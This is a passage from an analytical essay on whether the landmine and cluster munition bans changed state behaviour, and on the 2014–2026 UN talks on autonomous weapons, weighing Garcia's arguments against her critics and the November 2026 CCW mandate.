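The United States, which is outside the treaty, has weakened the norm. Garcia had called its restraint the "most startling example of non-use", but in November 2024 it decided to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) notes that mine survivors joined a protest against the decision when the treaty's members met in Cambodia later that month to review their progress. Although the United States was sending mines rather than laying them, the decision undermined the near-disappearance of the legal trade, which Garcia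 had counted among the treaty's main effects. Ukraine had also promised never to acquire such mines.

Fear of attack only partly explains which states belong to the mine ban. Norway also borders Russia but has remained a member. Lebanon, where Israel and Hezbollah have fought repeatedly, has recently joined, along with the Marshall Islands and Tonga. These cases suggest that some governments support the ban for reasons other than safety, as Garcia would expect. But the states that left were among those with the most immediate reason to want mines, so their departure is more informative than the continued membership of states that face no invasion.

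### Cluster munitions and the loss of stigma

Members of the cluster munition ban have a better record, and for them the change in law did bring a change in conduct. According to Mines Action Canada, nobody has confirmed a case of a member using, making or transferring the weapons since joining. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) adds that no member still has declared stocks to destroy.

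The record is much worse among countries outside the treaty. Of the 1,063 casualties in 2025, 946 came from attacks in Ukraine and Myanmar and only 117 from remnants. Unlike the landmine total, this figure mostly measures the effects of current attacks. Thailand fired cluster munitions into Cambodia during a border conflict in 2025, and Iran repeatedly fired them at Israel in 2026.

Garcia had argued that Russia's and Georgia's denials and excuses in 2008 were a sign of stigma. By her own test, the stigma has since weakened, because governments have become more open about the weapons. Particle.news' *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025 Finds 1,200+ Civilian Casualties in Ukraine* (2025) mentions a Thai acknowledgement connected with the border fighting. American policy is even harder to reconcile with her 2012 prediction that no country aspiring to the moral high ground would use cluster munitions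 again. The United States did not fire them in Ukraine, but it transferred them to the Ukrainian army at least seven times between July 2023 and October 2024. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress it planned to move nearly 50,000 more American-made munitions from Turkey to Ukraine. Handicap International says a private Bulgarian company was to take part, although Bulgaria belongs to the ban. If the delivery goes ahead on those terms, it may end the members' clean record on transfers.

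Halts in production can also be reversed. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, but in September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to produce them for the United States. The campaign's researchers found new production in nine countries, including Poland, Romania and South Korea.

Some stigma remains. Every year the General Assembly votes on a resolution supporting the convention. In December 2025, 138 states voted in favour, including 25 that are not parties to it. Only Russia and the United States voted against, the United States for the first time. Voting for such a resolution requires little of a government, but most governments evidently still prefer to be seen supporting the ban.

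Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munition convention on 6 March 2025, citing the threat from Russia. In a statement published by Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), Tamar Gabelnick, director of the Cluster Munition Coalition, said that this had already affected the landmine treaty and warned of a "wider domino effect". If she is right, Garcia's mechanism, by which a ban on one weapon made the next easier to argue for, can also work in reverse, since one departure made the next easier to defend. The evidence for this is not strong, because Lithuania and its neighbours faced the same danger and might have left the landmine ban anyway.

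### Did governments give up anything they needed?

In 2011, the international relations scholars Neil Cooper and Keith Krause offered a less flattering explanation of the bans. They argued that such treaties remove weapons whose military value is already falling and make the remaining ones look more respectable. A government can give up its landmines, gain credit for being humane and keep buying missiles and bombers with less criticism than before. This criticism would apply even if every member complied perfectly.

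Garcia answered part of this in 2015, though she named only Krause. She presented his argument as a concern that separate initiatives might defeat the larger aim of reducing the world's weapons. She replied that states had banned landmines and cluster munitions even though armies across the world recognised their military use. Cluster munitions were important in NATO doctrine and made up 80 per cent of American artillery. But the American figure gives her argument little support, since the United States never joined the ban. Norway would have been a better example because it did give up a large part of its arsenal.

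Garcia also denied that the treaties were isolated, writing that the landmine ban changed how governments thought about other weapons, such as cluster munitions. For these two weapons, at least, this is a good answer to the charge that banning some weapons makes others respectable, because the mine ban exposed cluster munitions to criticism instead of protecting them. But the two weapons do much the same kind of harm, so the answer does not extend far beyond them. Nothing comparable has happened to ordinary bombs and artillery shells, even where they kill more people. The Arms Trade Treaty does cover missiles and bombers, but it regulates their sale on the premise that most sales are legitimate.

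The recent withdrawals weaken both sides' arguments. If landmines had become obsolete, Finland would hardly want a million of them, so the governments that renounced them gave up something that might have been useful. But many European members accepted the ban when invasion seemed unlikely, and five withdrew when that changed. Cooper and Krause may therefore have been wrong that the weapons themselves had lost value. For these five governments, the value of landmines depended on how likely they thought war was, and it rose again when Russia attacked Ukraine.

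Garcia had become less optimistic well before these withdrawals. Her review essay *Shifting International Security Norms* (2017) begins with a crisis of the liberal international order, citing Russia's annexation of Crimea, the war in Syria, Britain's decision to leave the European Union, and the rise of illiberal governments in countries once regarded as models of democracy. These shocks, she writes, had reopened debate about the norms that protect peace and security. If established norms are open to debate, governments can also replace them with worse ones, so a change in norms is not always progress. The withdrawals could establish a new norm, under which a government may set aside a humanitarian ban whenever a dangerous neighbour ignores it.

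## The autonomous weapons talks and Garcia's later work, 2017 to 2026

Despite her doubts about the international order, Garcia again calls for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons in *The AI Military Race* (2023), and she draws on many more precedents than in her earlier work. Allison Pytlak summarises the argument in Global Policy Journal's *Book Review*. Garcia accepts that armies will use AI but, as in 2015, she objects to "the delegation of decisions to target and to kill" to an algorithm.

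### Common good governance

Garcia calls her proposal common good governance, meaning that governments and other organisations work together to create global public goods for the benefit of all peoples. An intact ozone layer is one such good, since it protects everyone. She expects this to come about through "transnational networked cooperation", which has five requirements:

- authoritative knowledge about the problem
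- precautionary frameworks, which govern a danger before anyone has proved the harm
- epistemic communities, or networks of specialists who share an understanding of the problem
- transnational advocacy networks, such as the campaign against killer robots
- cooperation to promote urgency

This list describes the people who want an agreement better than it describes the governments that would have to accept one. Her 2015 conditions at least required that a weapon lose its prestige and that governments care about their reputation. When the book appeared, autonomous weapons arguably met all the new requirements except precautionary rules, which the campaign is trying to obtain. Specialists had studied the weapons for a decade, the campaign was worldwide, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a treaty by 2026. Three years later there was no treaty, so meeting these requirements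 is evidently not enough to produce one, or at least not quickly.

The book's precedents include the bans on nuclear and chemical weapons and the agreements on the ozone layer, the oceans and outer space. Garcia finds that they share features such as measures to reduce distrust, a role for scientists and the creation of "spheres of peace". The chemical weapons ban is probably the most useful comparison. The 1993 convention treats any toxic chemical, not just those on a fixed list, as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal for treating water but not for filling shells. This shows that governments can prohibit one use of a technology that also has innocent uses. But the convention relies on inspectors who visit chemical plants, and Washington and Moscow had already agreed to destroy most of their stocks.

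The other cases have similar limits. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty was a true preventive ban, because it prohibited nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed them there. But neither superpower had much need for such weapons, since its missiles on the ground could already reach the other. When governments agreed in 1987 to phase down the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, manufacturers were already working on substitutes. The obvious substitute for an autonomous drone is one that a human pilots over a radio link, but an enemy can jam the link, which is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy.

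As with blinding lasers, the leading powers took part in all three cases, which again supports Garcia's earlier appeal to Washington.

Pytlak praises the book for explaining the law and the technology clearly and for Garcia's first-hand knowledge of the negotiations. She also finds it slightly repetitive, and warns that its focus on autonomous weapons may disappoint readers who want a wider account of military AI. Pytlak once sat on the steering committee of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so her verdict that Garcia's case for challenging these weapons is sound carries less weight, though her summary is no less reliable.

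### Critics of the landmine template

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer also want restrictions on autonomous weapons, but they think campaigners have relied too much on old methods. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), they compare the campaign with those against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. Unlike a landmine, which a government can count and destroy, autonomy is a function that an army can add to many kinds of weapon, sometimes with new software alone. Rosert and Sauer therefore favour a rule requiring human control rather than a ban on a category of weapon. They also advise campaigners to argue more from human dignity than from the danger to civilians, because better machines could weaken the argument about civilians.

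They criticize the campaign's strategy, not Garcia in particular, and she had already partly addressed their criticism by asking states to prohibit delegating the decision to kill. But the criticism weakens her use of the landmine and cluster munition treaties, which worked partly because everyone could see what a government had given up.

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss raise a deeper difficulty in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018). They argue that research on norms in general pays too much attention to public debate and law. Armies also create norms when they develop, test and use weapons, because what they do routinely comes to seem appropriate. For example, the crew of an air-defence gun may have a few seconds to approve or cancel an attack chosen by a computer. If navies work this way for decades and nobody objects, a few seconds to decide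 becomes accepted as human control, and diplomats who later try to define the term will find it hard to ask for more.

This is awkward for Garcia because she shares the premise that norms shape what states want. If practice creates norms as readily as treaties do, every year of talks without a result favours the armies already using the technology. Michael Horowitz, who with Scharre questioned the idea of a ban in 2014, warned in February 2026 that the talks might become detached from what happens on the battlefield. His warning, too, is about diplomacy in general.

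### From expert meetings to a draft text

The CCW's members held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016 and then decided to set up a formal group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group began work in 2017 and endorsed eleven non-binding principles in 2019. The members did not ask it to agree by consensus on the elements of an instrument until November 2023, and then "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be anything from a treaty to a political declaration, so this wording did not commit anyone to new law.

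The group's Dutch chair collected the elements in a draft known as the rolling text. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This defines the weapon by its function, as Rosert and Sauer would expect. The draft would make some autonomous weapons illegal and subject others to rules, so a definition can include the Phalanx gun without banning it. Groves's objection that such definitions describe the Phalanx then becomes an argument about where to draw the line between the two groups.

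In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Lawyers disagreed about how much this settled, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?".

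Meanwhile, the UN General Assembly in New York, where no state has a veto, had taken up autonomous weapons. Resolutions on disarmament go first to a committee in which every member state can vote, and then to the full Assembly. The first resolution on autonomous weapons received 164 votes in the committee in November 2023 and passed the full Assembly that December by 152 votes to four. A second passed the full Assembly in December 2024 by 166 votes to three. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for the latest resolution at the committee stage on 29 October 2026.

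The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against its successor in 2025. In February 2026, it and China both declined to endorse the declaration of an international summit on military AI in Spain, even though the declaration was only a voluntary statement of principles.

### The November 2026 mandate

The CCW's members met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for a review conference, which they hold about every five years. Guterres, whose deadline fell that year, urged them to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). The ICRC, which had not backed a ban in Garcia's early years on the subject, now supported a new protocol. Its support brought the campaign closer to the coalition that Garcia's theory requires. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent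 the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* described the weapons as "already a reality".

The campaign had also gained something like the core group she described. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a protocol that would bind the states that joined it. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) gives the timetable. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, then offered a slower version. The table compares both proposals with the previous mandate and what the conference adopted.

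| | Task | Time allowed | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate of 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument | Completed September 2026 | Not prejudged |
| Proposal by seven countries | Negotiate a draft protocol | 25 days in 2027 | Binding protocol |
| Peru's draft | Negotiate a draft protocol | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | Binding protocol |
| Mandate of November 2026 | "Elaborate" an international instrument | Two years, to 2028 | Left open |

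The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November. Its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said the 128 members had agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes him as saying the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which it can only regulate. The members will still decide by consensus.

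Some governments had objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference replaced it with "elaborate". A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention five years later. Losing the word "protocol" was more serious, because the experts can now fulfil their mandate with a text that is not legally binding.

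About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia's objection to the rules of procedure also forced the conference to cancel some of its formal meetings. The majority still won a two-year timetable for the experts, who may yet write a treaty.

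Accounts of the outcome differ mainly because they compare it with different things. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, spoke of a glass "half full or half empty". The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). It was a step forward from the 2023 mandate, because the experts are now to write an instrument and not only its elements. The Associated Press reported that the effort to set firm rules "ran aground", in a story carried by ABC News as *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). That is also accurate if the outcome is judged against Guterres's deadline or the seven countries' proposal.

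The pessimists have the better case, because the states that opposed binding rules in 2026 will have the same veto in 2028. The conference gave them two more years to develop the weapons and no new reason to change their position. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. It is less clear how far the technology had already moved. The Associated Press cites activists who say that armed drones have chosen and struck targets independently in a few cases, but that armies have not yet deployed them widely. A treaty could therefore still come before widespread use, though not before the first use.

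### Routes around the consensus rule

When earlier talks in Geneva ended with similar results, Canada and Norway invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere. In November 2026 campaigners wanted to do the same. Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) said, "We must take the issue elsewhere", and some former military officials also thought states should be prepared to consider it. The seven countries that proposed a protocol could lead such a process, but none of them is a major developer of autonomous weapons, whereas Norway had its own cluster munitions to give up.

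States could also negotiate a binding instrument within the convention. Under Article 8, any member can propose a new protocol, and the UN secretary-general must then ask the others for their views. If a majority agree, which means at least 65 members, the UN convenes a negotiating conference open to every state, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) explained in a briefing before the review conference. Enough members support a binding instrument to reach that majority in principle, but a government that favours a treaty in a speech may hesitate to force a conference on the United States and Russia. The convention also says that such a conference adopts protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which states agreed by consensus in 1980. Opponents who failed to block the conference could therefore still claim a veto over the protocol.

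Negotiators might also make the prohibition narrower. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on its law and policy blog on 3 December 2026, argues for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The landmine treaty similarly banned mines that people set off but not anti-vehicle mines. Such a ban would not affect torpedoes that home in on ships or guns that shoot down missiles, so it would avoid much of the difficulty that Scharre and Horowitz raised. It also fits Garcia's moral argument closely, because she objects to machines that decide to kill people. However, it would not protect the crew of a tank or truck that a drone attacked as a vehicle.

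### Garcia's newest assessment

In 2015 Garcia had hoped that the United States would lead a ban. By 2026 it was among the main opponents of a ban, and she no longer relied on it to lead one. In her chapter of the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, written before the November conference, Garcia (2026) expects medium-sized and small states to keep leading the effort to develop norms. She says that geopolitical tension and disputes over definitions have held up the Geneva talks, and that the consensus rule makes breakthroughs hard. The talks could move to the General Assembly, where she says a two-thirds majority would be enough, but she warns that this "may fail to get the major military powers' buy-in".

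That is more cautious than her position in 2015, when she expected a ban to influence even the states that rejected it, making their refusal matter much less. She does not explain the change. Her vote totals make the General Assembly look slightly more favourable than it was. She gives 164 votes for the resolution of December 2023, but that is the committee's figure from November. Her figure of 165 votes for a resolution in November 2024 is also the committee's, and that resolution concerned military AI in general.

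Garcia thinks the chance to govern military AI is passing, because armies are building the technology into their institutions and will find it hard to remove. Bode and Huelss make a similar argument. She is less specific about what should be done. Her recommendations include confidence-building measures, transparency, legal accountability and technical safeguards, but not a ban on autonomous weapons. This is partly because most of the chapter concerns decision support systems, which analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. She grants that AI in military decision-making could bring faster responses and fewer casualties, but fears that commanders will rely too heavily on its recommendations and that fast-moving events will leave them little time to think. She considers the use of AI in nuclear command the gravest danger.

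These systems show how little a treaty on autonomous weapons might cover. Under the expert group's working definition, a program that recommends a target to an officer is not an autonomous weapon, because a person still gives the order. The ban would therefore not cover an attack in which an officer approves such recommendations every few seconds, even though the officer may exercise hardly more judgment than the crew of an automatic gun.
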